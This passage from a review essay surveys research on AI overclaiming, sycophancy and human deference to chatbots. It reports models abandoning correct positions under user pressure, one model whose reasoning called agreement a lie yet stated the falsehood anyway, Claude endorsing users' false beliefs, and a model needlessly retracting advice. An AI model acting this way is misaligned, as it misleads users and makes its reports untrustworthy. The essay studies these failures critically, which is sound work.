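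When a model refers someone to a doctor, it claims less authority, which may or may not be an improvement. In one scenario, a model suggested common painkillers for frequent migraines. When challenged, it apologised, said it wasn't authorised to give medical advice and told the user to see a professional, although the user had told it nothing new about the migraines. If the referral was appropriate, the model should have included it in the first answer, and if the first answer was fine, the model shouldn't have withdrawn it. DeVilling describes a clearer case, in which a model was right to back down. It had overclaimed by giving the exact time in Tokyo, and it admitted that it had no access to a clock only when the user asked.

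Keeping a claim is overreach only if the claim is unwarranted. Two AI judges found that about 96% of the first answers to the factual questions were correct, and a hand check of 50 answers gave similar results. The challenges contained no evidence, and the researchers made them whether or not the answer was right. A model that kept every factual claim would therefore have been right to do so about 96% of the time. The 65% figure is not a rate of overclaiming, and Alnasser and colleagues describe how models behave without judging whether the behaviour is appropriate. For explanations and advice, there was no similar way to mark the first answers as right or wrong.

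The results for the first layer are also the least certain. Across all four layers, the automated grader agreed with a human expert on 82% of the labels in a sample of 320 replies. On the first layer, which records whether the model kept, softened, dropped or replaced its claim, they agreed only 71% of the time. Two human experts agreed with each other only 69% of the time, so the categories themselves seem hard to apply. Much of the difficulty was in telling a kept claim from a softened one. It is safer to combine those two categories and say that models kept at least part of their claim in about 83% of replies.

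The averages hide large differences between models. GPT-5.2 dropped its claim in 0.8% of replies, while a small DeepSeek model did so in 40%. Size doesn't explain the gap, since another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, dropped its claim in only about 2%. The results also varied with the type of challenge. When giving advice, models were 9 percentage points more likely than usual to keep a claim if the user called it baseless, and 7 points less likely if the user said the model wasn't qualified.

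### Giving way without evidence

Overclaiming is different from sycophancy, in which a model drops a correct answer because the user is unhappy with it. The painkiller model overclaims if it sounds 95% certain but is right only 75% of the time, even if nobody objects. If it abandons a correct answer when the user says "I don't think so", it is sycophantic, even if it had expressed the right amount of confidence. Fixing one problem doesn't necessarily fix the other. If the model never changed its answers, it would never abandon a correct one under pressure, but it would still be wrong 25 times in a hundred and overclaim by 20 percentage points.

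Changing an answer isn't always sycophantic, and tests differ in how they handle this. SycEval, a widely used test, challenges a model's answers to mathematical and medical questions with increasingly forceful objections. The first only contradicts the answer, and later ones add a claim to expertise, then a justification, then a made-up citation. SycEval counts any change between right and wrong as sycophancy, calling a change from right to wrong "regressive" and the reverse "progressive". *FIGS* (2026), a newer test, separates giving way without new evidence from correcting a mistake after a valid challenge, and criticises SycEval for counting both as sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) deals with this by treating only regressive changes as clear errors.

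The direction of the change isn't a perfect guide either. If a model corrects a wrong answer just because the user seems annoyed, the correction is luck, and the model would probably have dropped a right answer too. A model may also change a right answer because a made-up citation misled it, rather than to please the user.

The simplest test of how easily a model is swayed is to object without giving a reason. Alnasser and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which models reversed their answers about 46% of the time after being asked "are you sure?" In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026), the rate for three small, older models ranged from 0.8% for Gemma-2-9B to 38.6% for Llama-3.1-8B. Language models therefore differ in how easily they are swayed.

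Newer and larger models also give in if the user keeps arguing. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a user who is sure of something false and never backs down. The simulated user replied to each answer from the tested model with a new argument, choosing from 24 tactics such as emotional appeals and false analogies. The conversation ended after 25 turns or when the tested model collapsed, meaning it stated the falsehood as true, in its own voice and without conditions.

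| Model | Collapsed within 5 turns | Collapsed within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% |

These figures are for 100 questions with a false assumption built in. They include two to eight questions per model where the model didn't give the correct position even at the start. The models did better when the falsehood was a stereotype about a group of people. They collapsed within 25 turns in 20% to 62% of those cases, and GPT-5.6 Terra never collapsed within five.

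Few real users would argue for 25 turns, so the final column probably overstates how often this happens in practice. The test is also strict: one bad reply ends the conversation and counts as a collapse, even if the model would have corrected itself in the next reply. Claude Sonnet 5 judged all the replies, including its own, and a human annotator agreed with its verdicts 86% of the time on the questions with false assumptions. Judging errors could change the figures noticeably, but they are unlikely to explain the large rise in the rates between turn 5 and turn 25.

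By this definition, a collapse involves both failures, since the model gives way for no good reason and then overclaims by stating the falsehood flatly. Among models that made their written reasoning available, Tang and colleagues found that the reasoning still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of the collapses they analysed. In one conversation, the simulated user insisted that traffic lights detect cars by weight. DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that sensors in the road detect metal, but gave in at turn 12. In its reasoning, it had described agreeing as a lie and planned to add a correction, but it left the correction out of its reply.

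## Do people defer more than they should?

In experiments, people often accept wrong answers from AI systems. Guo and colleagues count this as too much deference only if people could have done better with what they knew at the time. The evidence of such excess deference is weaker than press reports suggest, and some of the same experiments also show people ignoring good advice.

### Shaw and Nave's reasoning puzzles

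Shaw and Nave (2026) report the best-known experiments in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. They ran three, with 1,372 people in all, and registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants tried to solve seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the most famous puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people first think it costs 10.

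The survey included a chatbot, based on GPT-4o, that participants could consult. For each puzzle, randomly chosen hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation in both cases, so about half its answers were wrong. Participants decided whether to open the chat, what to ask and whether to use the answer.

In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 had the chatbot. Those who had it opened the chat on slightly more than half the puzzles, and when they did, they adopted 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. People working alone solved 46% of the puzzles, while those with the chatbot solved 71% when it was set to be right but only 32% when it was set to be wrong. People with the chatbot were also more confident in their answers than people working alone (77% on average, compared with 65%).

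Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that someone adopts an AI system's output with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, such as using a calculator for one step of a problem. But they didn't observe how much scrutiny anyone applied. They counted it as surrender if someone opened the chat and gave the chatbot's wrong answer, even though that person could have thought about the puzzle and found the tempting answer convincing.

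People who reported more trust in AI opened the chat more often and followed more of its wrong answers. But they filled in the trust questionnaire after the puzzles, so their experience with the chatbot may have affected their ratings.

### Where the figures of 73% and 80% come from

Press reports give two figures for how often people accepted wrong answers. The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined ‘cognitive surrender’* gives 80%, while Slashdot's *'Cognitive Surrender' Leads AI Users To Abandon Logical Thinking, Research Finds*, quoting Ars Technica, gives 73.2%. Both come from the paper, which reports 79.8% for the first experiment alone and 73.2% for all three combined. In the combined results, people rejected the wrong answer and solved the puzzle in 19.7% of cases, and rejected it but gave a different wrong answer in the remaining 7.1%.

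Neither figure includes puzzles on which people never opened the chat. Shaw explains this in Dolan's (2026) interview, *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds*, but the press summaries leave it out. In the first experiment, people opened the chat on 53% of the puzzles for which it had a wrong answer, so they adopted the chat's wrong answer on about 42% of those puzzles (0.53 × 0.80).

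Many of these people would have got the puzzle wrong anyway, because the chatbot gave the wrong answer that people tend to think of themselves. Shaw and Nave didn't record what people thought before opening the chat, but their results allow a rough estimate. Having the chatbot lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points on the puzzles for which it had a wrong answer. If it affected only people who opened the chat, they lost about 27 right answers per 100 chats (14.3 / 0.528). So of the 80 wrong answers that people adopted per 100 chats, about 27 replaced a right answer and about 53 made no difference to their score.

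### Time pressure, pay and feedback

The second experiment gave about half of its 485 participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. Everyone had the chatbot on all but one randomly chosen puzzle. On that puzzle, 33% of people with the time limit found the right answer, compared with 47% of those without the limit. Time pressure also lowered accuracy when the chatbot was available, but it didn't reliably change how well people chose which of the chatbot's answers to follow. People without the limit adopted 80% of its right answers and 75% of its wrong ones, compared with 67% and 72% for people with the limit.

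When the chatbot was right, it made up for the lack of time. Among people with the time limit who opened the chat at least twice, accuracy was 71% when the chatbot was right and 12% when it was wrong. Accuracy was 34% among those who opened it once or never.

In the third experiment, with 450 people, some participants received 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had solved it. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% for people without pay or feedback. They also accepted slightly more of its right answers (92% compared with 88%), so they weren't simply more suspicious. Their discrimination, a signal detection measure of how well people tell right answers from wrong ones, was about 1.2, compared with 0.3 for the other group, while their tendency to accept answers differed little.

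The same people received both the money and the feedback, so it isn't clear which one led them to reject more wrong answers. The result also doesn't show that they trusted the chatbot less. When people worked without the chatbot, pay and feedback raised accuracy from 42% to 64%, so people probably rejected more wrong answers partly because they had worked out the right ones. If so, participants who got neither pay nor feedback accepted wrong answers partly for lack of effort. Even with pay and feedback, people still accepted 58% of the wrong answers.

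### Could participants have expected so many errors?

Someone who knew ChatGPT from everyday use was unlikely to expect it to get half of a set of short puzzles wrong. Shaw and Nave report how much participants trusted AI in general, but not how many errors they expected. A participant who expected the chatbot to be right 95% of the time, and knew they could solve fewer than half of such puzzles alone, would have had good reason to follow it.

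Feedback would have corrected this expectation slowly. Suppose someone has seen ChatGPT answer 20 easy questions and get 19 right. In the experiment, they consult it three times and learn that two of the answers were wrong. If they treat all 23 answers alike, ChatGPT's record is still 20 out of 23, or 87%. A sensible person might suspect that these puzzles were different, but they had only six puzzles with the chatbot to find out.

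On the other hand, people could have checked many of the answers quickly. If the ball costs 10 cents, the bat costs $1.10 and the two together cost $1.20, which contradicts the puzzle. Anyone who did this sum would have rejected the chatbot's answer, however much they trusted it. The results are therefore good evidence that people skip easy checks when little is at stake, but weaker evidence that they misjudge how reliable chatbots are.

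Even with half its answers wrong, the chatbot seems to have helped slightly.

| Group | Solved without the chatbot | Solved with the chatbot available |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 46% | about 51% |
| Second, no time limit | 47% | 52% |
| Second, 30 seconds per puzzle | 33% | 39% |
| Third, no pay or feedback | 42% | 50% |
| Third, pay and feedback | 64% | 63% |

Accuracy was higher with the chatbot in four of the five groups, though some of these differences are small enough to be chance. By the same rough method as before, right answers from the chatbot in the first experiment led people to solve about 46 more puzzles per 100 chats, and wrong answers led them to solve 27 fewer. The group given pay and feedback did well on its own and was the only one that got no overall benefit.

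Whether people deferred too much therefore depends heavily on the error rate the researchers chose. If the chatbot had been right 95% of the time and people had behaved as they did in the first experiment, they would have solved about 69% of the puzzles (0.95 × 71 + 0.05 × 31.5). They could have solved 95% by copying every answer, so the same behaviour would clearly have been underreliance. Shaw and Nave themselves say that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational" and can be the best policy when the system is better than the person.

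### Answering when one doesn't know

People can also defer too much by answering a question they should have declined. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on this with 3,132 people. (Quattrociocchi and Capraro also helped propose the idea of Epistemia.) Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that a language model was unlikely to have read about, so nearly all the AI advice was wrong.

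In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while those who could ask for AI advice declined 6%. In a replication, the figures were 44% and 3%. Declining was just as rare in a later experiment where the advice appeared automatically, so the effect doesn't depend on people choosing to ask.

Another of the experiments added payments and asked people how confident they were. Some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer.

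| | No AI, no money | AI, no money | No AI, money | AI, money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| Answered correctly | 28% | 10% | 33% | 17% |
| Average confidence | 30% | 76% | 38% | 74% |

With money at stake, people asked for advice slightly less often (4.9 times out of six, versus 5.4 without it) and got more answers right, but they still declined very few questions. In two later experiments that reminded people of the money more often, those with AI and money at stake declined 7% or 8% of questions.

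At these stakes, answering a question makes money on average only if the chance of being right is above 50%. People with AI lost more than six cents per question on average, while people without it lost between one and three cents, depending on how unanswered questions are counted. Even people without AI answered too often, since they would have lost nothing by declining every question. People with AI were 74% confident, so answering was sensible given their confidence, but that confidence was far too high.

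The drop in "I don't know" answers may reflect sensible reliance on a tool that participants thought was good. Marcoccia and colleagues reject this explanation because the advice was usually wrong, but participants didn't know that. The researchers also tried the questions on GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which all failed on the hardest question but were frequently right on the others. A person who assumed that the AI in the experiment was as good as these would have made a reasonable mistake. The experiments do show that people rarely notice when a question is of a type that a language model may be bad at.

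### Confident wording and long explanations

*Overreliance risk* is an attempt to combine how models write with how people respond. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, a study from July 2025, defines it as

overreliance risk = reliance rate × overconfidence rate,

where the reliance rate is how often people rely on strongly worded answers, and the overconfidence rate is the share of such answers that are wrong. People relied on strong wording 66% of the time in English and 79% in Japanese. For GPT-4o, 11% of strongly worded answers in English were wrong, as were 15% of those in Japanese. The risk was therefore about 7% in English and 12% in Japanese. For the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, it was 25% and 55%.

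The error rates come from multiple-choice questions in many subjects, while the reliance rates come from the geography task described earlier. Multiplying the two assumes that people are as likely to rely on a wrong answer as on a right one. If 15% of strongly worded answers are wrong and people rely on 65% of such answers overall, the formula gives a risk of about 10%. But if people spot some of the mistakes and rely on only 40% of the wrong answers, the true risk is 6%.

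The formula also leaves out the effort of looking up an answer, so it can't show whether relying on strong wording about 65% of the time (the average across four languages) is too much or too little.

The models in the study, GPT-4o and two versions of Llama 3.1, came out in mid-2024, so their error rates are weak evidence about current models. If 2% of a newer model's strongly worded answers were wrong, the same reliance rate would give a risk of 1.3%. The reliance rates may be less outdated, since participants never saw whether an answer was right, but people's habits may also have changed.

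Explanations can also raise people's confidence without helping them judge the answers. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, tested 301 people with answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o (UC Irvine, 2025).

The models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78, where 0.5 is guessing. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored only 0.59 to 0.60. In another experiment, longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling which were right (0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none). This effect of length is better evidence of misplaced trust than people's average confidence is. The researchers chose questions that the models often got wrong, so people may have been too confident on average because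 they expected fewer errors, but length was a poor reason to believe an answer whatever error rate they expected.

### Ignoring good advice

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* also contains evidence of underreliance. On the multiple-choice questions, participants answered after seeing the model's answer and agreed with it 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Accepting the model's answer in those cases would have given them only about one more right answer per 100 questions (18 × 0.06).

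Participants had some sense of which answers were weak. The models were right about half the time overall, but only 39% of the time when participants disagreed with them. The participants' own choices were also better than picking at random from the three remaining options, which would have been right about 20% of the time. Participants had reason to be less confident in the models' answers to these questions, but they would have done better to keep them.

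Shaw and Nave's participants also rejected some correct advice. In the first experiment, they rejected only 7% of the right answers they saw. In the second, they rejected 20% without the time limit and 33% with it, although some people with the limit may have run out of time to use the answer. People never saw many more of the right answers because they left the chat closed on nearly half the puzzles. This may not have been a mistake, since some presumably wanted to solve the puzzles themselves and had no financial reason not to.

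Shaw and Nave cite two earlier studies with contrasting results. People avoided algorithms after seeing them make mistakes in a 2015 study by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, but preferred an algorithm's advice to a person's in a 2019 study by Logg, Minson and Moore. Research on the weight of advice found that people tend to give advice from other people less weight than it deserves. So a person who gives a model's advice more weight than a colleague's isn't necessarily giving the model's too much.

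### Deference in ordinary conversations

Experiments test people on questions that researchers choose. To study ordinary use, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations on Claude's consumer website from one week in December 2025. Some of the researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

To protect privacy, the researchers had language models read the conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5 filtered out clearly irrelevant ones, such as purely technical requests. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on several scales and described what had happened. Finally, software grouped similar descriptions, and a language model summarised each group.

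The scales measure three kinds of "disempowerment potential", the potential for a conversation to leave someone with false beliefs, or with judgments or actions that don't fit their own values.

| Kind | What could happen | How it most often arose |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The user comes to believe something false | The AI endorsed what the user already believed |
| Value judgment distortion | The AI's moral judgment replaces the user's own | The AI passed judgment on someone's character |
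| Action distortion | The user acts against their own values | The AI wrote a complete message or script to use |

Severe cases were rare. Severe reality distortion potential, the most common of the three, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two each appeared in more than one in 10,000. If people had 100 million conversations a day with a chatbot, about 76,000 of them would have severe reality distortion potential at that rate.

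Moderate or severe cases of any kind were much more common when people discussed personal matters. They made up about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and 5% of those on health and wellness, but less than 1% of those on software development, which accounted for about 40% of use.

Some of this is overclaiming by the model. The most common source of reality distortion was Claude endorsing the user's beliefs. The second most common was "false precision", in which Claude gave specific answers to questions that nobody could answer so exactly, most often about what somebody else was thinking or feeling. A model that has read only one side of a quarrel doesn't have the authority to declare that the other person "is clearly a narcissist".

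Sharma and colleagues also looked for *authority projection*, in which a user regards the AI as an authority whose guidance is superior or definitive. They class it as an "amplifying factor", which may make harm more likely without being harmful itself, rather than as one of the three kinds of disempowerment potential. They note that it is normal and appropriate to treat a doctor as an authority. In a mild case, a user might write "you're the expert on this", and in a moderate one, a user might regularly say things like "you know better than me". In severe cases, the user submits to the AI completely, sometimes as if it were divine.

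Authority projection was much rarer than signs that the user was vulnerable, which were severe in about one in 300 conversations. When it occurred, users most often treated Claude as an expert, mentor or adviser. Some called it "Master" and asked permission for everyday decisions. The scale also picked up conversations in which the user played the master and Claude the servant, the opposite of what it was meant to find. Other conversations involved role-play, in which a user may call Claude "Master" but ignore its medical advice. Users may also follow that advice exactly without giving Claude a title.

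The researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message that Claude had written. They found signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations and of action distortion in 0.018%, but none of value judgment distortion. Users who projected more authority onto Claude were more likely to show such signs, but this is a correlation, and those users may have been in more difficult situations to begin with.

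Sharma and colleagues think these figures are probably too low, since most people who regret following advice don't go back and tell the chatbot. But errors by the rating model could also make them too high. A rate of 0.048% is about 720 conversations in 1.5 million. If the model wrongly flagged one in 5,000 ordinary conversations, about 300 of those 720 would be mistakes. In validation tests, more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, and this measure counts "moderate" and "severe" as a match.

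### How users rated these conversations

Users seem to like many of the conversations that could disempower them. Sharma and colleagues studied a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations, from late 2024 to late 2025, that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. For all three kinds of disempowerment, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a larger share of thumbs up than average.

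The pattern was different when there were signs of actual harm. Conversations in which users had acted against their values, or adopted a moral judgment that wasn't their own, got much lower ratings than average. This is unsurprising, because the researchers identified many of these conversations by users' expressions of regret. But conversations in which users had adopted false beliefs still got higher ratings than average. People who believe something false usually don't know it's false, so their high ratings don't show that the conversation went well.

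These ratings come from the minority of users who rate conversations, and those users may be unusual. Each rating covers a whole conversation, so it may reflect Claude's kindness or speed rather than its claims. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious reply. Moderate and severe cases became more common in this set over the year, but the researchers couldn't tell whether Claude had changed, its users had changed, or different people had started leaving ratings.

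### What conversation logs can't show about belief

Chat logs record what people type, which may show little about what they believe. Suppose someone asks Claude whether a new painkiller is safe with their blood thinner, reads that it is, types "thanks" and closes the window. They may be 99% sure of the answer or about to call a pharmacist, and the log would be the same. If Claude's answer was accurate and suitably cautious, the conversation would probably score "none" on all the researchers' scales. The low rates in *Who's in Charge?* are therefore not evidence that people seldom give models' answers too much weight.

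Logs don't record what people believed beforehand either. If a user tells Claude that their neighbours are spying on them and Claude agrees, the user may have been just as convinced before the conversation. To find out whether it changed the user's mind, researchers would need to know how confident the user was before and after. Sharma and colleagues also studied each conversation separately, so they couldn't see whether someone came back the next day with doubts, asked a friend or looked the matter up.

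A log also doesn't show whether a user's trust was warranted. It is reasonable to tell a model "You know better than me" about tax law if that's true, and the study didn't measure how often Claude or its users were right.

Interviews can reveal some of what logs leave out. In *Classifying Epistemic Relationships in Human-AI Interaction*, Yang and Ma (2025) interviewed 31 academics from different disciplines about using AI in research and teaching. They identified five types of relationship: instrumental reliance, contingent delegation, co-agency collaboration, authority displacement and epistemic abstention. The types differ in how much people trust the AI, how they assess its output, what they use it for and what standing they have as knowers.

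According to Alnasser and colleagues' summary, Yang and Ma found that these relationships vary with the task, the field and the person's expertise. If so, it may be misleading to say that someone defers too much or too little in general. A historian might check every date a model gives but accept its statistical advice without question, so an average level of deference would not describe the historian's behaviour in either case.

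Thirty-one interviews can't show how common each type is. They also depend on people knowing and reporting their own habits, and an academic who says they always check a model's answers may not always do so. Academics are also probably more used to checking sources than most people. Alnasser and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Kapania and colleagues in which users in India often regarded AI judgments as correct and safe regardless of the stakes.

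## What reduces authority overreach, and at what cost?

A remedy can change what the model claims, for instance by making its wording less certain, or how much authority the user gives it, for instance by prompting them to check its answers. Either kind can backfire, because people who trust a model less may also ignore it when it is right. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), people overrelied more when their trust in the AI was high and underrelied more when it was low. A good remedy has to prevent more harm from wrong answers than it causes by leading people to reject right ones. Paying people for correct answers and giving them feedback seemed to achieve this in Shaw and Nave's puzzles, but chatbot users don't usually get paid for being right.

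### Stating uncertainty

If the painkiller model is right 75% of the time, the obvious fix is for it to express 75% confidence. Strict prompts can make a model claim less, as they did with explanations of students' sensor data. Developers can also add a confidence percentage or highlight the doubtful parts of an answer.

Bo, Wan and Anderson tested highlighting and two other remedies on 400 people in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, published in 2025. Participants answered two hard logic questions from a law-school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They then saw advice from GPT-4o, which the researchers had made wrong about as often as right, and answered again. One group saw ordinary advice. The others saw advice with a reminder to verify it, advice with the model's least probable words highlighted in red, or advice that left out the final answer,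 so that they had to work it out. These are the results for the logic questions, counting only cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer:

| Type of advice | Followed it when right | Followed it when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 56% |
| With a reminder to verify | 71% | 44% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| With the final answer left out | 58% | 37% |

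If the model is right in 80 out of 100 such disagreements, then at these rates highlighting would stop people from following about four wrong answers but make them ignore about 11 more right ones. The drop in following right advice could be chance, but highlighting also took people longer to use and made them rate the advice as less helpful. Part of the problem may be that a word can have a low probability just because a synonym would have worked equally well.

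Showing uncertainty in more detail doesn't necessarily help. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), 192 people answered eight difficult medical questions with help from GPT-4o-mini, which was wrong on four of them. Some participants saw no uncertainty information. Others saw a single uncertainty figure for the whole answer, a figure for each step of the argument, or shading on individual words. Shading made people agree with the model more. The figures for each step made them search the web and follow links less, apparently because they relied on the figures instead. No version reliably improved accuracy.

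Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately used realistic confidence estimates in this trial. Such estimates are often high for wrong answers, so users can't rely on them to decide which answers to reject. Better estimates may help more. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of the evidence, reports that matching a model's explanations to its internal confidence narrowed the gap between users' confidence and the model's accuracy. A 2024 experiment found that "I'm not sure, but…" reduced reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal statement of uncertainty did.

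Changing the tone may also affect how carefully people read without changing what they believe. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people one moral judgment by a model, with reasoning in a hedged, neutral or confident tone. Readers were less likely to report an error in the reasoning when the tone was confident. If half would report an error when the tone was neutral, the estimated effect implies that about 38% would when it was confident. But tone made almost no difference to how much readers agreed with the judgment or trusted the model. People already have moral views, so tone might matter more on a question about drugs.

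### Showing the model's reasoning

Chatbots often show users the reasoning text that a model writes before it answers, or a summary of it. In *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (November 2026), Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues argue that this text doesn't explain the answer and invites people to defer to the model. Showing it looks like a remedy because a reader might spot a mistake.

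Lack and colleagues argue that a model's reasoning text encourages users to see the model as something that can reason, because it reads like a person thinking, with steps, doubts and changes of mind. People don't defer to everyone who can reason, but many also believe that machines are objective and overestimate their abilities, which makes a machine that seems to reason look worth deferring to. However, the text may not describe how the model reached its answer, and a smaller model may have written the summary that users see. Lack and colleagues therefore want to discourage people from asking models for reasons. They say doctors should judge an AI tool by clinical studies, as they do with drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands.

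The paper is conceptual, and Lack and colleagues say that displayed reasoning doesn't *necessarily* increase deference. The best experimental support comes from *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025), in which 752 people played hiring managers and judged 40 candidates each, first alone and then with advice from Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the last 20 candidates, participants also saw a personality rating that they knew the AI didn't have. In this second half, people who saw only the AI's recommendation agreed with it 77% of the time. Those who also saw its reasoning agreed about 81% or 82% of the time, depending on the reasoning's length.

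Having the personality rating raised accuracy by 18.2 percentage points for people who saw no reasoning, 16.2 points for those who saw brief reasoning and 15.0 points for those who saw more. Chen and colleagues conclude that the reasoning led people to use less of what they knew. This could affect someone who asks about a painkiller without mentioning their kidney disease. But the reasoning also modestly improved accuracy in the first half, when people had no extra information, so part of the difference may arise because people who saw it started out more accurate.

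*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested people who couldn't easily check a model's answers. Participants had finished high school and judged the model's answers to eight problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. Half the answers were wrong.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
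|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75% | 54% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66% | 51% |
| An argument for the answer | 74% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw the full reasoning accepted more right answers than people who saw only the answer, and no more wrong ones. Overall, 60% of their judgments were correct, the same as for people who saw arguments for and against. These results don't really support the paper's conclusion that displayed reasoning makes people accept answers whether or not they are correct. Each group had only 25 people, so differences of less than about 13 points could easily be chance.

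Readers notice some errors in displayed reasoning. In the study by Park and colleagues, 69% reported an error when the reasoning contradicted itself and 66% when it contained invented details, and both kinds of error lowered agreement. But only 39% reported an error when the reasoning left out an important step, compared with 16% when nothing was wrong. Displayed reasoning is therefore a poor safeguard when the problem is a missing fact, such as the user's kidney disease.

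Reasons can be useful even if the model didn't rely on them, provided they are easy to check. If a model says that a painkiller thins the blood, for example, the user can look this up. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a set of five studies, with 731 people in all, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. Expertise seems to help too. Lack and colleagues cite experiments on skin diseases in which explanations made laypeople more likely to follow wrong advice, while experienced doctors were more resistant. A blanket rule against giving reasons would therefore protect some users but deprive others of useful information.

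### An AI that doesn't claim authority

Woodruff and Hewitt go further in *Epistemic Agency in the Age of Large Language Models*. They propose an AI "Knowledge-Building Partner" that would support people's inquiries without claiming epistemic authority, and would leave reflective control to the person.

They set requirements for the prompt, the system and the model. With the painkiller question, for example, a prompt might tell the model to ask what the user already knows and to give evidence on both sides. The system around the model might link each claim to its source and keep the user's own reasoning on screen. Training might reward the model for helping people test a claim instead of persuading them of it.

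The Partner appears to be untested, but researchers have tried parts of the idea. *ConvoLearn* (2026) trained a small model, Mistral-7B, on 1,250 dialogues in which teachers used a knowledge-building style to teach Earth science to a simulated student. Thirty-one teachers gave the trained model an average rating of 4.10, compared with 2.59 for the original and 2.87 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. This suggests that training can change a model's manner, but it doesn't show that students learn more or defer less.

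*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a related proposal, "Evaluative AI", in which the system gives evidence for and against each possible answer without recommending one. Palod and colleagues also gave participants arguments for and against, but showed them the model's answer too. The closest test of the proposal is the version of the advice in Bo and colleagues' trial that left out the final answer. It made people less likely to follow wrong advice on the logic questions, but they took much longer. On the jar questions, the share who moved at all towards helpful advice fell from 91% to 67%, perhaps because finishing the calculation seemed like too much trouble.

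Withholding a verdict usually does more harm than good when the user only needs the right answer and the model is more accurate than they are. If the user is right 60% of the time and the model 90%, the evidence alone would have to raise the user's accuracy by 30 points to match the verdict. People often struggle to benefit from a better model even when they can see its verdict. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. The median score was 76% for doctors with a language model and 74% for those without one. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. In a later trial on treatment decisions, the model improved doctors' performance, but *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* notes that they still did no better than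 the model alone.

These doctors may well have granted the model too little authority, and withholding its verdict would have done little to help. Withholding a verdict makes more sense when the user is a student who wants to learn, or someone who knows important facts that the model doesn't. A model can also give a verdict without overreaching. If it answers "this is probably safe, and I'm right about three-quarters of the time on such questions", and that figure is accurate, it claims some authority but no more than it deserves. A model that is right 90% of the time and disclaims all authority claims too little.

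### Answering first

A milder option is to show the model's answer only after the user has given their own. Researchers call this a *cognitive forcing function* because it makes people think before they can accept the model's answer. Users can also see whether they disagree with the model, and disagreement is a reason to be less confident in its answer.

The best-known evidence is a 2021 experiment on nutrition decisions by Buçinca and colleagues, which predates ChatGPT. According to *AI Watchdog*, forcing functions, such as making people wait for the advice, reduced overreliance more dependably than explanations did. But in a later study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, three forcing functions failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations. They were especially ineffective for people who don't much enjoy thinking hard.

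The trials by Bo and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues can't show whether answering first helps, because every participant did so. They do show that it isn't enough. With ordinary advice, Bo and colleagues' participants still switched to the model's answer in 56% of the cases where it was wrong, and showing reasoning increased agreement in the hiring experiment.

The main drawback is the time it takes. On the logic questions, people spent longer on their first answer than on considering the advice, though part of that time went to reading the question, which they would have had to do anyway. With a model that is right 97% of the time, most of that effort won't change the final answer. It may still be worthwhile for a pharmacist who needs to stay in practice, but it is a lot to ask of someone with a quick question.

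### Sources and links

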